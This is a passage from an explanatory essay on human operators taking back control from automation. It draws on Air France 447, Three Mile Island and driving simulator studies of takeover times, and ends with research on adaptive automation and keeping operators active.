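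Discounting a contradictory reading can be quite reasonable. Suppose an operator is 95 percent sure of one explanation, which is odds of 19 to 1 over the only alternative. Each new reading changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the reading if the first explanation is right / chance if the alternative is right)

If a contradictory reading is four times as likely under the alternative explanation as under the first, the odds fall to 19 to 4, and the operator should still be about 83 percent sure of the first explanation. After a second such reading the two explanations are almost equally likely, and after a third the alternative is clearly more likely. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent, which they are not if one faulty sensor feeds several displays. An operator may be right to set aside the first contradictory reading, but will never change the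 diagnosis if they treat every later reading as if it were the first.

Perrow also suggested external reasons for this behaviour. An operator who expects to be blamed may follow the rules so that the record will protect her, even when she knows they do not fit the case. This could explain some of the hesitancy on his list, although he did not make that connection. He also thought digital readouts, though more precise than dials, made it harder to picture a pressure rising or a limit approaching.

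Perrow gave no figures for how often first explanations are right. He based his account on studies of decision-making and of refinery operators, and did not say that people who had been watching decide differently from people who had been in control.

### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. In its final report, the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the end of the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the Atlantic almost two years later.

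The flight had been calm for hours. The autopilot kept the aircraft at 35,000 feet while the automatic throttle controlled its speed. At about 2:00 the captain left the cockpit to rest, and a second copilot, whom he had just woken, took his seat. The first copilot remained the pilot flying, which meant supervising the autopilot. Both men were paying attention. They warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence, turned about 12 degrees to the left, adjusted the weather radar, slowed down slightly and switched on the engine de-icing.

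Ice crystals then blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system responded as designed. It rejected the unreliable data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic throttle, and switched to a mode called alternate law, which has fewer protections. The computers would no longer stop a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall.

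The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The times below are in minutes and seconds from that moment, and some are approximate.

- **0:00.** The pilot flying says that he has the controls. The aircraft rolls to the right, and he corrects this but also pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. The speed on the left-hand display drops from about 275 knots to 60.
- **0:11.** The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds, and then notes the change to alternate law. The pilot flying moves the stick almost from stop to stop and raises the nose to 11 degrees.
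- **0:13 to 0:31.** The other copilot reads out messages from the screen in a disorganised way. He sees that they are climbing and asks his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowers the nose somewhat, but the aircraft keeps climbing. The left-hand speed display is now correct again, at 223 knots.
- **0:46.** The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full power and pulls the nose up.
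- **1:01.** All three airspeed displays are working and agree. The aircraft reaches its highest point, about 38,000 feet, with the pilot still pulling.
- **1:32.** The other copilot takes control. The pilot flying takes it back almost at once, and neither of them announces what he has done.
- **1:37.** The captain comes back. Within seconds all the recorded speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.
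- **1:57.** The pilot flying says that he has no more displays. About 15 seconds later he pushes the nose down. The speeds become valid again and the stall warning returns.
- **3:42.** Both copilots move their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying tells his colleague to take the controls.
- **4:23.** The recording ends.

AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's summary of the cause, which begins with the conflicting airspeeds and goes on to "inappropriate control inputs". The crew noticed the failure quickly and the pilot flying took over at once, but the difficulty began with the control inputs he then made.

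The BEA concluded that startle played a major part, both in the first movements that upset the flight path and in the pilots' failure to understand the situation. A reflex can explain the large, rapid stick movements of the first seconds and the rest of the first half-minute, but the next four minutes need another explanation. By 0:44 the pilot had the wings under control and the nose at about 6 degrees, and the wings were meeting the air at a safe angle. Most of the climb was over by then, and the full stall developed only after he pulled the nose up again.

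Landman and colleagues think the pilots may have believed they were flying too fast. Their training had given more attention to the dangers of excessive speed than to stalls at high altitude. A fear of overspeed would explain why the pilot flying later cut the power to idle, but it does not fit his earlier choice of full power when the stall warning started. He may have had no settled explanation of what was happening for most of the descent. This also fits the model, in which people who lose a frame and find no replacement react to one thing at a time.

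The warnings made it harder to work out what was wrong. The stall warning depends on sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft, and the computers ignore these sensors when the measured speed is very low. The warning therefore stopped as the stall deepened. About half a minute later the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, which raised the measured speed enough to bring the warning back. To him, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the warning. This would have misled even a pilot who had been flying by hand all night.

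Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous six months, so inexperience with the original fault is not a good explanation either. They had less recent practice at handling the aircraft near the ground. One had made nine landings in six months and the other 16, and lost skill may have contributed. The captain's return did not help. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours and had been away for only about ten minutes, but he came back just as the speed readings disappeared and the warning stopped.

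The investigation also looked at 13 earlier incidents in which aircraft of the same Airbus family had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The crews kept control in all of them. Perrow complained that nobody made this kind of comparison. Those pilots had also been supervising an autopilot when their readings failed, so neither passive monitoring nor faulty readings are enough to explain the crash. Either could still have made the crash more likely, and 13 incidents are too few to show that the risk was small.

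### Three Mile Island

Perrow's leading case, the accident at Three Mile Island, developed more slowly. When the reactor shut down early on 28 March 1979, the operators faced more than 100 alarms within minutes and had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell far behind. The operators took eight minutes to realise that closed valves were blocking the backup water supply to the steam generators, and dealing with this distracted them from the reactor.

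Meanwhile coolant was escaping through the stuck relief valve. The indicator light showed only the command sent to the valve, but when it went out, the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, which was evidence that the valve was still open. But the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, and the operators had grown used to high temperatures there. They discounted the reading for a sensible reason, much as Perrow said people do, and held to their first explanation for more than two hours.

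At Three Mile Island, the indicator was misleading from the start and the operators had too many signals to sort through. On Air France 447, the first fault was simple, familiar and over in about a minute, and the most misleading signals came later, because of what the crew had done. Perrow's theory of complex systems fits Air France 447 less easily than Three Mile Island, because the pilots created most of their own emergency.

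Both crews had been supervising automatic equipment and then got misleading information, so we cannot tell from either accident how much passive monitoring contributed and how much the misleading information did. Some of the staff at Three Mile Island had also spent hours working to clear a blocked pipe, and that work probably set off the shutdown.

### Whether the watching caused the confusion

The simulator study by van den Eijkel and colleagues suggests how much the type of failure matters. All 20 pilots identified the failing engine, which had its own gauges. Only six suggested that ice had caused the other problem, which no gauge showed. Others blamed a jammed elevator, a trim fault, or passengers or cargo that had moved. The hidden failure was evidently much harder to explain, and most of the pilots misunderstood it even though they had flown by hand in one of their two encounters with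 it.

Some crews have coped well with failures that were harder to understand than either of these. On 4 November 2010 an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, about four minutes after takeoff from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and cut fuel, hydraulic and electrical lines. The captain used the autopilot to level off. He expected the automatic throttle to reduce the power, but saw that it had stopped working and pulled the thrust levers back himself.

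Dozens of fault messages then appeared, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them. They did not transfer fuel between tanks because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. When the autopilot disconnected for the last time, on the approach, the captain flew the rest of the approach by hand. The aircraft landed nearly two hours after take-off, and nobody was hurt.

Qantas 32 shows that a loud, sudden and baffling failure need not disorient a crew. Its pilots had only just taken off and had hardly begun monitoring, which may be why they coped better than the crew of Air France 447. But they also had other advantages, any of which could explain the difference. There were five pilots in the cockpit, two more than usual, because one captain was being trained as an examiner and another was supervising him. The autopilot kept flying while they thought, and the aircraft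 stayed controllable long enough for them to work slowly and methodically.

To tell whether passive watching or hidden failures disorient pilots, researchers would have to vary the two independently. Half of the pilots would fly by hand for a long period and half would watch an autopilot. In each group, some would face a failure that the gauges showed clearly and others a hidden one. Researchers would record when each pilot noticed the problem, when they first explained it correctly and what they did first. If watching disorients people, the watchers should take longer to explain even the clear failure. If hidden failures cause the disorientation, both groups should do badly with those and well with the clear ones. If the watchers did worse than the other group only on the hidden failure, that would suggest that each condition makes the other worse.

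Such an experiment would be expensive. Landman points out that the same event will not surprise a pilot twice within a reasonable period, and that people in a simulator always expect something to happen. Each pilot would therefore provide one useful result. Researchers would need about 90 pilots in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in correct first actions from 70 to 50 percent. The experiments described here each used 20 to 26 pilots in total.

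Airlines could partly answer this question with recordings from ordinary flights. For each unexpected autopilot disconnection, they could check how long the autopilot had been on and how smoothly the crew took over. This would include the many takeovers that went well and never reached an accident investigator. The recordings would not show what the pilots believed was happening, so someone would also have to ask them soon after they landed.

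## How long people need to take back control

A driver may have less than ten seconds to take over when automated driving stops on a motorway, whereas the crew of Qantas 32 had nearly two hours to understand their aircraft and land it.

The time budget is the time between the call to take over and the moment when action comes too late. If the failure is silent, the clock starts at the failure itself. For a safe handover, the budget has to cover everything the person must do:

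time budget ≥ time to notice + time to look + time to resume the controls + time to understand + time to act

The last term is the time the manoeuvre takes, such as braking to a stop. Some steps overlap, since a driver can check a mirror while reaching for the wheel, so the sum is a cautious estimate. But any term can be much longer than usual, for instance when startle or surprise delays the response. The condition also has to hold for whoever is at the controls.

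Most measurements of how long people need to take back control come from research on automated cars, where the driver's job depends on the type of automation. With supervised automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in unprompted. With conditional automation, the driver may read or play a game until the car issues a takeover request. Most of the research concerns conditional automation, even though only supervised automation involves passive monitoring.

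### Hands return before understanding does

A driver can get back to the wheel quickly because the movement is much the same in every emergency. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time people took to get ready to steer or brake hardly varied between situations. The time a driver needs to understand the situation depends much more on the traffic. The driver has to find out what the car could not handle, where the other vehicles are and how fast they are approaching, and can look in only one direction at a time.

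Researchers usually report takeover time, measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Many count an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A driver can therefore have a short takeover time by braking immediately, even without understanding why braking is needed.

These thresholds come from an early simulator experiment reported in *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013). The researchers told 32 BMW employees that an automated car was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them an absorbing visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes at 120 km/h, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and a takeover request sounded at the same moment. Half the drivers had five seconds before they would hit it, and half had seven. A smaller group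 drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

Drivers given five seconds to take over first braked after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven braked after 3.1. Both groups began to respond in time, but often responded badly. Few of those who changed lane looked over their shoulder first. Some drivers given five seconds stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free. In the five-second condition, peak accelerations averaged more than twice those of the manual drivers, and in the seven-second condition they averaged about three times as much.

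A late start explains part of this harshness, but perhaps not all of it. After their first input, drivers with the seven-second budget had slightly more time left than manual drivers with five seconds, but they still manoeuvred more harshly. We would expect this if they had put their hands back on the wheel before they understood the traffic. But the comparison is weak because it involves only five manual drivers, one of whom had moved over before the obstacle appeared.

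In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2017) continued to observe drivers after they took over. Twenty people answered trivia questions on a tablet in a moving simulator at the University of Iowa. On average, they took control 4.1 seconds after an ordinary request, but their gaze often took more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern. Schwarz and colleagues concluded that drivers may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after taking over.

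The gaze figure is probably too high. Schwarz and colleagues calculated the share of time each driver spent looking at the road over a running 17-second window, and estimated when it would reach 70 percent. If the window covered the preceding 17 seconds, a driver who looked up at once and kept looking at the road would still take about 12 seconds to reach 70 percent. Their steering measure has no such window. It varied more in the first 30 seconds than in the next 30, which suggests that at least some drivers took that long to settle.

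### Drivers who are in no hurry

Most early experiments tested drivers in emergencies. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton looked instead at routine handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Reading made drivers slower and their times more variable.

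The same research group's *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* puts the difference between unhurried and urgent takeovers at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds for the median driver. It also recommends against designing for the average takeover time, because some drivers take much longer.

These long times do not show that people need 25 seconds to take back control. In the Iowa experiment, each drive ended with a highway exit, which the car announced in three increasingly urgent stages of ten seconds each. The largest group of drivers took over after 22.4 seconds on average, about 2.4 seconds into the final stage. Evidently, they could have taken over much sooner but waited because nothing required them to hurry.

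*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown.

Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study to estimate what lengthens or shortens the response:

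| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or tablet | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound instead of sight alone | 1.41 s faster |
| Being able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, sound and anticipation are each based on five studies or fewer. Urgency and holding a device strongly predicted takeover time in all three of Zhang and colleagues' analyses, while age had no consistent effect. They argued that takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability, and that older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

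Their statistical model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. In an urgent situation, a driver with a visual task on a mounted screen should take 2.15 seconds. Holding the device multiplies this by 1.26, having to allow for other traffic by 1.20, and low urgency by 1.59. Someone with all three would take

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59 ≈ 5.2 seconds

This is still an average over drivers. Conditions with longer average times also had a much wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the slowest drivers fall further behind the average when it is already long. Zhang and colleagues warned that their results could not show what time budget is safe, because crashes depend on extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

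### Recommended time budgets

Liang and colleagues tried to turn such findings into a time budget, made up of the predicted takeover time and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre safely. Across ten experiments, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds, giving a budget of 8.65 seconds. The budgets recommended in individual studies ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

These recommendations depend heavily on what the researchers chose to test. Liang and colleagues list 11 studies, eight of which recommended a time budget at least as long as the longest one tested. Finding that seven seconds works better than four does not show that seven is enough. The few studies with much longer budgets suggest that safety stops improving at some point, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore expect outcomes to improve and then decline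 as the budget grows, but nobody has measured where the peak is. They favour a budget that adapts to the driver and the situation.

Four companies recorded 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which took an average of only 1.14 seconds. This is much faster than the simulator average, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the public, because the companies were testing prototypes with trained drivers whose job was to watch the road and be ready.

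### Watching the road and hitting the obstacle

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested ordinary drivers who had to watch the road and would get no request to take over. On a Swedish test track, 76 people supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The researchers had told them that the system had limits and that they were responsible for stepping in. The vehicle ahead then pulled out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car. Twenty-one drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

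Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed the videos in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). The obstacle came into full view about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, with reminders to enforce the rule, but this made no difference to how they responded. Some of the drivers without this rule crashed before touching the wheel. Of the drivers who crashed, 95 percent said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

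These drivers needed almost no time to look, and many needed none to reach the controls, but they had not grasped that they had to act themselves. An emergency stop from 70 km/h, the car's top speed in the test, takes about 24 metres on a dry road, so they had less than two seconds to wait and see whether the car would brake. A camera that checks the driver's eyes or a sensor that detects hands on the wheel would have rated many of them as ready.

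Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, so trust seems to have been decisive. However, the drivers gave these ratings after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle while waiting for the car to brake is likely to say that they trusted it.

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports a more hopeful result from a later experiment on the same track, again using the balloon car. None of the 48 drivers crashed. Fifteen had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver. The other 33 had conditional automation and got a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. If the true crash risk had been 28 percent, the chance of 15 drivers all avoiding the obstacle would have been less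 than 1 percent.

The 33 drivers had been free to read or use their phones, so they had probably watched the road less than the people who crashed in the earlier experiment. But they had at least six seconds before the obstacle came into full view, and when they switched the automation off, a voice told them to drive the car. Pipkorn and her co-authors concluded that these drivers clearly understood that they were now responsible. They also suggested that simulator studies make automation look worse than it is because the request to take over comes at the moment the danger appears, so drivers have to put down a tablet and deal with an emergency at once. That timing may explain much of the harsh driving in Gold's experiment.

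The two track experiments used different drivers and instructions, so the request may not explain the whole difference. Still, paying attention to the road is evidently not enough if the driver thinks someone or something else will act.

Supervised driving systems can fail on public roads without prompting the driver to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes a car that had its driving assistance switched on when it hit a vehicle at a roadworks site on a straight, well-lit expressway in December 2022. The car gave no warning or takeover prompt before the collision.

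### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36.1 metres a second, or 361 metres in ten seconds. This example assumes that the car issues a takeover request 361 metres before a blocked lane and keeps its speed until the driver brakes. The time to first braking comes from Gold's experiment. For the steps before braking, Gold and Klaus Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers given seven seconds to take over first looked at the road after 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.8 seconds.

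| Step completed | Time since request | Distance covered | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the request and looks at the road | 0.9 s | 33 m | 329 m |
| Touches the wheel | 1.8 s | 65 m | 296 m |
| Starts to brake | 3.1 s | 112 m | 249 m |

How much time remains for understanding depends on how hard the driver is willing to brake. The stopping distance is

distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

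An emergency stop on a dry road, at about 8 metres per second squared, takes 82 metres. That would have left the driver 167 metres, or 4.6 seconds, to keep working out what was happening before braking. A gentler stop at 3 metres per second squared, which is much safer for the traffic behind, takes 217 metres and would have left only 0.9 seconds.

Even this may be optimistic. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza cite an estimate that each extra second drivers are given adds 0.27 seconds to the takeover time, because people use the time they have. At that rate, the average driver given ten seconds instead of seven would start to brake after about 3.9 seconds, leaving almost no spare time for a gentle stop.

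Anyone who starts braking later than 7.7 seconds after the request will hit the obstacle even with an emergency stop, unless they can steer around it or the car has already begun a fallback manoeuvre. A driver who starts braking at eight seconds would hit it at about 44 km/h. The average driver therefore has enough time in this example, but the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would brake too late if they were just as slow in an emergency.

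### Minutes in control rooms and on ships

In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, a conference paper on industrial control, Johnsen and Park (2025) write that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis.

Johnsen and Park calculated the ten-minute figure, although their paper presents it as an observation. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, says that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, and they divided the hour by six. The result is the rate of alarms that an operator can keep up with, which tells us little about how long it takes to understand one. An operator might deal with a familiar alarm in one minute and need the other nine for the rest of the job.

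Johnsen and Park compare this with two shorter times. The pilots who ditched an airliner in the Hudson River in 2009, after birds disabled both engines, took about two minutes to decide what to do. Johnsen and Park treat this as an exceptional minimum because the crew were experienced and had a well-designed cockpit. The aircraft had also only just taken off, so the case is weak evidence about people who have been monitoring for hours. The second time is the one to three minutes of machine processing that ships' collision-avoidance radar aids need to identify a problem. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a range of two to ten minutes.

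Ten minutes is thus a rule of thumb, and the times in real crises can be shorter or longer. The operators at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and more than two hours to understand that another valve was stuck. Air France 447 hit the sea less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

Operators of ships and process plants often have more time to take over than drivers do, but not always enough. A ship at 20 knots covers more than three nautical miles in ten minutes. The *Royal Majesty* ran aground at most ten minutes after the lookout reported blue and white water. If the officers had needed ten minutes to find their true position and turn the ship, they would have been too late.

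### What the experiments leave out

Simulator drivers have little time to get bored or to build up the trust that comes from months without a failure. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma make this point about takeover studies in general in a 2021 critique, as summarised by Visual Expert, a website about human factors. Gold's participants rode for about 14 minutes, and Eriksson and Stanton's received a prompt every 30 to 45 seconds. The drive on the Swedish track lasted 30 minutes, which is still short compared with a year of commuting.

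Participants also expect something to happen. In 92 of Zhang's 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions, so many had already practised taking over. A second takeover is about a second faster than the first. Some drivers never responded, and researchers left them out of the averages. Drivers received a takeover request in 486 of the 520 conditions, so we can learn very little about silent failures from the pooled figures.

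All of this makes simulator times too short, but the lack of danger may make them too long, because drivers may feel less need to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars, too few to show which error is larger. Zhang and colleagues think the comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the times. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that holding a phone slows a takeover, but much less safe to assume that seven seconds is enough on the road because it was enough in a simulator study.

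## Keeping the operator active before anything fails

Operators who suddenly take over spend much of the available time working out what they would already know if they had been doing the job. Designers can try to keep them involved while the equipment runs normally, instead of allowing more time for the takeover. In his 1982 report, Perrow saw no easy solution to passive monitoring but suggested several ways to reduce it.

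### Discretion, company and reversed monitoring

Perrow wanted operators to have more discretion over how a system runs. He favoured equipment with several routes to the same result, steps that operators can delay or undo, and better ways to get information from the automatic system. To choose a route, operators need to know how the parts affect one another, and he expected this to slow the loss of skills they would need in a crisis. Discretion is also safer when operators can undo a bad choice.

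He also suggested equipment that two or more people must coordinate to operate, since people who work together exchange information about the system. He criticised an automated Navy warehouse where each worker would spend a whole shift on a lift, following a computer's orders, out of sight and hearing of everyone else. He preferred the approach of European shipping, where designers had begun to plan equipment for the whole bridge crew and junior officers learned to question their seniors' doubtful decisions. Perrow did not say whether accidents fell as a result.

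Perrow's most radical suggestion was to have machines monitor people. The operator would run the system while a computer gave warnings, asked questions and projected what would happen next. He thought the difference from having people monitor machines might be subtle but could matter a great deal for attention and skill. One example is a driver who steers while the car warns of drifting out of lane. If the car steers and the driver supervises, the roles are reversed, even though the two cars may have nearly the same sensors.

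Perrow had no experiments to support these ideas. *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems* (Idaszak and Hulin, 1989) mentions an encouraging case from a biscuit factory. New equipment gave the oven operators, all men, rapid feedback on production, which they used to adjust the temperature and change the biscuits. Production improved and the men found their work more interesting. But Perrow had warned that successes with decentralised decisions seldom spread, even within the companies that achieved them, and that failures were rarely reported. The case also doesn't show that the men would cope well if an oven broke down.

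### Crews who learned the system and crews who waited for alarms

Idaszak and Hulin ran a closer test with 112 male students, who worked in crews of two. Each student looked after 12 or 13 components of an imaginary process on a screen. When a component's value drifted to a limit, a mark appeared. If the student did not correct the value with the arrow keys, an alarm symbol followed. A nature film also played in the room, which students could watch if their attention wandered.

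The active crews learned to use the rules connecting the components and were told to keep the process stable by correcting values before an alarm. The passive crews were told that the computer would apply the rules and set off alarms, so they did not need to watch the screen all the time. Both groups had the same equipment. Some crews in each group also had to talk continuously, while the others had to work in silence.

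| Measure | Active crews | Passive crews |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a limit | 6.7 s | 8.8 s |
| Time to detect an alarm | 3.1 s | 4.8 s |
| Score on questions about the film (maximum 42) | 11.9 | 24.6 |
| Remarks about the task, in crews that talked | 106 | 50 |

The passive crews evidently took up the invitation in their instructions to watch the film. They had at most ten seconds to detect each limit, so their average of 8.8 seconds suggests that they let many time out. The difference in alarm responses is more informative, because both groups were supposed to deal with alarms. When they drew the system afterwards, active crews recalled only about one more component value on average. Their advantage may therefore have come mostly from looking at the screen more.

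Eight minutes into a second session, some components stopped responding to corrections. The students then had up to 20 minutes to trace the fault through a diagram, working backwards from four components whose condition they knew.

Idaszak and Hulin concluded that active crews were better at diagnosis, but they reported no overall advantage, only effects that depended on conversation. When crews talked during the diagnosis, the active ones gave the most plausible answers and the passive ones the least plausible. This pattern was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.08), and the active crews who talked also took the longest. Talking during the earlier monitoring made passive crews slower to diagnose the fault, and that result was significant.

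Conversation also had mixed effects while the system was working. It slowed the detection of alarms in general. Talking helped active crews correct problems faster but slowed passive crews down, though this difference was again only marginal. The passive crews talked nearly as much as the active ones, but about half of what they said was unrelated to the task.

Perrow complained that some nuclear plants discouraged operators from talking in case the conversation turned personal, although he thought personal conversation was necessary in any organisation. This experiment gives some support to the plants' policy. Company may help operators mainly when they have work to discuss. If so, giving an operator something to do would help more than adding a second person.

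*Always in (partner) action?* (2025), a more recent experiment on simulated flight, also found that the value of a partner depends on the task. Pairs steered better than individuals only when they were in a flexible frame of mind, ready to switch between tasks. On tasks that required quick responses to signals, a partner helped most when people were in a stable frame of mind, concentrating on one thing.

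Idaszak and Hulin also concluded that active participation reduced boredom during monitoring and stress during diagnosis, although none of the seven scales built from their questionnaire measured boredom. Active crews said that monitoring took more effort and motivation. For passive crews, difficulty and effort rose more sharply when the fault appeared, which is a mild version of the jump from tedium to frenzy that worried Perrow. Passive crews also thought the diagnosis demanded more judgement, but this finding was significant only at a lenient 10 percent level.

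The experiment's main limitation is that it varied the instructions but not the automation. Every student had values to correct, so the passive crews were less idle than an operator whose plant needs no corrections for weeks. Encouragement cannot keep such an operator active for long if there is nothing to adjust. The students also monitored for less than an hour, and the effect of a good briefing might wear off over months. Still, changing the instructions takes little effort and would be worth trying in a real control room.

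### Giving a task back for ten minutes

Adaptive automation changes how much work the machine does while the system is running, and can shift some of it back to an operator who has too little to do. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, its original purpose was to have operators do small manual tasks from time to time, because they performed badly when they only monitored for failures.

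Adaptive automation makes a passive operator more active only when it gives work back, but designers also use it to take work away from busy people. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which people controlled an unmanned aircraft and a ground vehicle. When they became worse at noticing changes on the display, the computer took over part of their work, and their attention improved. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* combines the two aims into one, keeping workload within a suitable range, since too little work can be as harmful as too much.

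Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same kind of tracking and fuel tasks as in the complacency experiments. An automatic system looked after the engine readings, and people had to notice when it failed. The experiment lasted for three 30-minute sessions:

- **First 40 minutes.** The engine task is automatic for everyone, and all groups detect few of its failures.
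- **Next 10 minutes.** One group does the engine task by hand. In a second group, only people whose monitoring has fallen below a set standard do so. For the control groups it stays automatic.
- **Last 40 minutes.** The engine task is automatic again for everyone. Both groups that had the task returned to them now detect significantly more failures.

Participants who worked on the engine task by hand did it for 10 of the 90 minutes, or 11 percent of the time. That is a small share of the time if the benefit lasts, but the experiment measured it for only 40 minutes. An airline crew on an eight-hour flight might need several periods of manual work.

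It is also unclear why the ten minutes helped. People may have learned how the engine readings behave, as Kessel and Wickens's participants apparently learned how the cursor behaved by controlling it. They may have remembered that the readings mattered, or benefited from a change of routine. Parasuraman and colleagues could have tested the last explanation by interrupting another group with an unrelated task. Their participants had two manual tasks throughout, so the result is better evidence of a remedy for complacency in busy people than of one for inattention in people with nothing to do.

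### Who should make the switch

An operator who has become complacent may see no need to take a task back. A computer can force the operator to take it back, but the operator may then lose track of who is doing what.

Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, examined this problem for NASA. Seventeen students kept the water in two reservoirs within limits while watching two other displays. One display showed four gauges, which a student could reset by hand or leave to the computer. Sometimes the students made every switch between manual and computer control of the gauges. In other conditions, the computer took over the gauges when a student's performance fell, and either the student or the computer decided when to return them to manual control.

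Montgomery counted mode errors, in which students tried to reset a gauge while the computer was handling the gauges. As a share of the screen updates under automation, these were:

| Who switched to automation | Who switched back | Mode errors |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 1.4% |
| Computer | Student | 6.1% |
| Computer | Computer | 9.4% |

Students who made all the switches between manual and automatic control themselves were less confused about who was in control. But their detection rate on the gauges was only 86 percent, compared with 93 to 95 percent when the computer chose when to automate based on performance across all the tasks. These students used automation much less, partly because the scoring rewarded them for resetting gauges themselves.

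In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch and the student made the change. This compromise reduced mode errors. Neither experiment tested how well people took over when the automation failed.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, also found advantages in letting people decide whether to hand over a task. They had 24 US Army aviators do four computer tasks at once. Their system predicted each aviator's workload from a model of the tasks, and either took over a task or suggested that the aviator hand it over. Aviators understood the situation better, and trusted the automation more, when they made the decision themselves.

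The computer could use signals from the operator's body instead of a model. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues compared a trigger based on brain activity with switching by the operator. Vogl and colleagues point out that bodily signals are noisy and differ between people. Performance is easier to measure, but someone who only monitors may do very little that can be measured until a failure occurs.

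A computer could detect that an operator has been inactive for a long time and ask them to take a task back at a quiet moment. This seems a sensible compromise, because the operator would still know who was in control. Its weakness, which Montgomery's students did not face, is that an operator who can decline the task may do so every time, and those who decline most often may be the ones who most need it.

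### Leaving more of the job to the person

Designers can also choose a permanently lower degree of automation, accepting poorer routine performance in the hope that operators will respond better to failure. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this in a simulated air traffic control task. Automation helped people detect aircraft on conflicting paths. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, people who had been using the lower degree of automation resolved it faster.

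The benefit of keeping the operator active depends on which part of the job stays with the person. In the game with coloured boxes, Kaber and Endsley found that players let the most boxes reach the centre when they had no automation. They let the fewest reach it when the computer alone proposed the options, or when the player and computer both proposed options and the computer chose. But the second arrangement was also one of the two in which players took longest to recover from a failure.

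Action support was a better compromise. The player made every decision and shared the work of carrying it out with the computer. Players dealt with many more boxes than they did by hand, and avoided the especially poor recoveries that Kaber and Endsley found when boxes went into a queue. It may therefore be enough to help people with each action while still requiring them to start it. In a car, this could be steering assistance that makes the driver's movements more accurate but acts only when the driver steers.

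### Practice on a schedule

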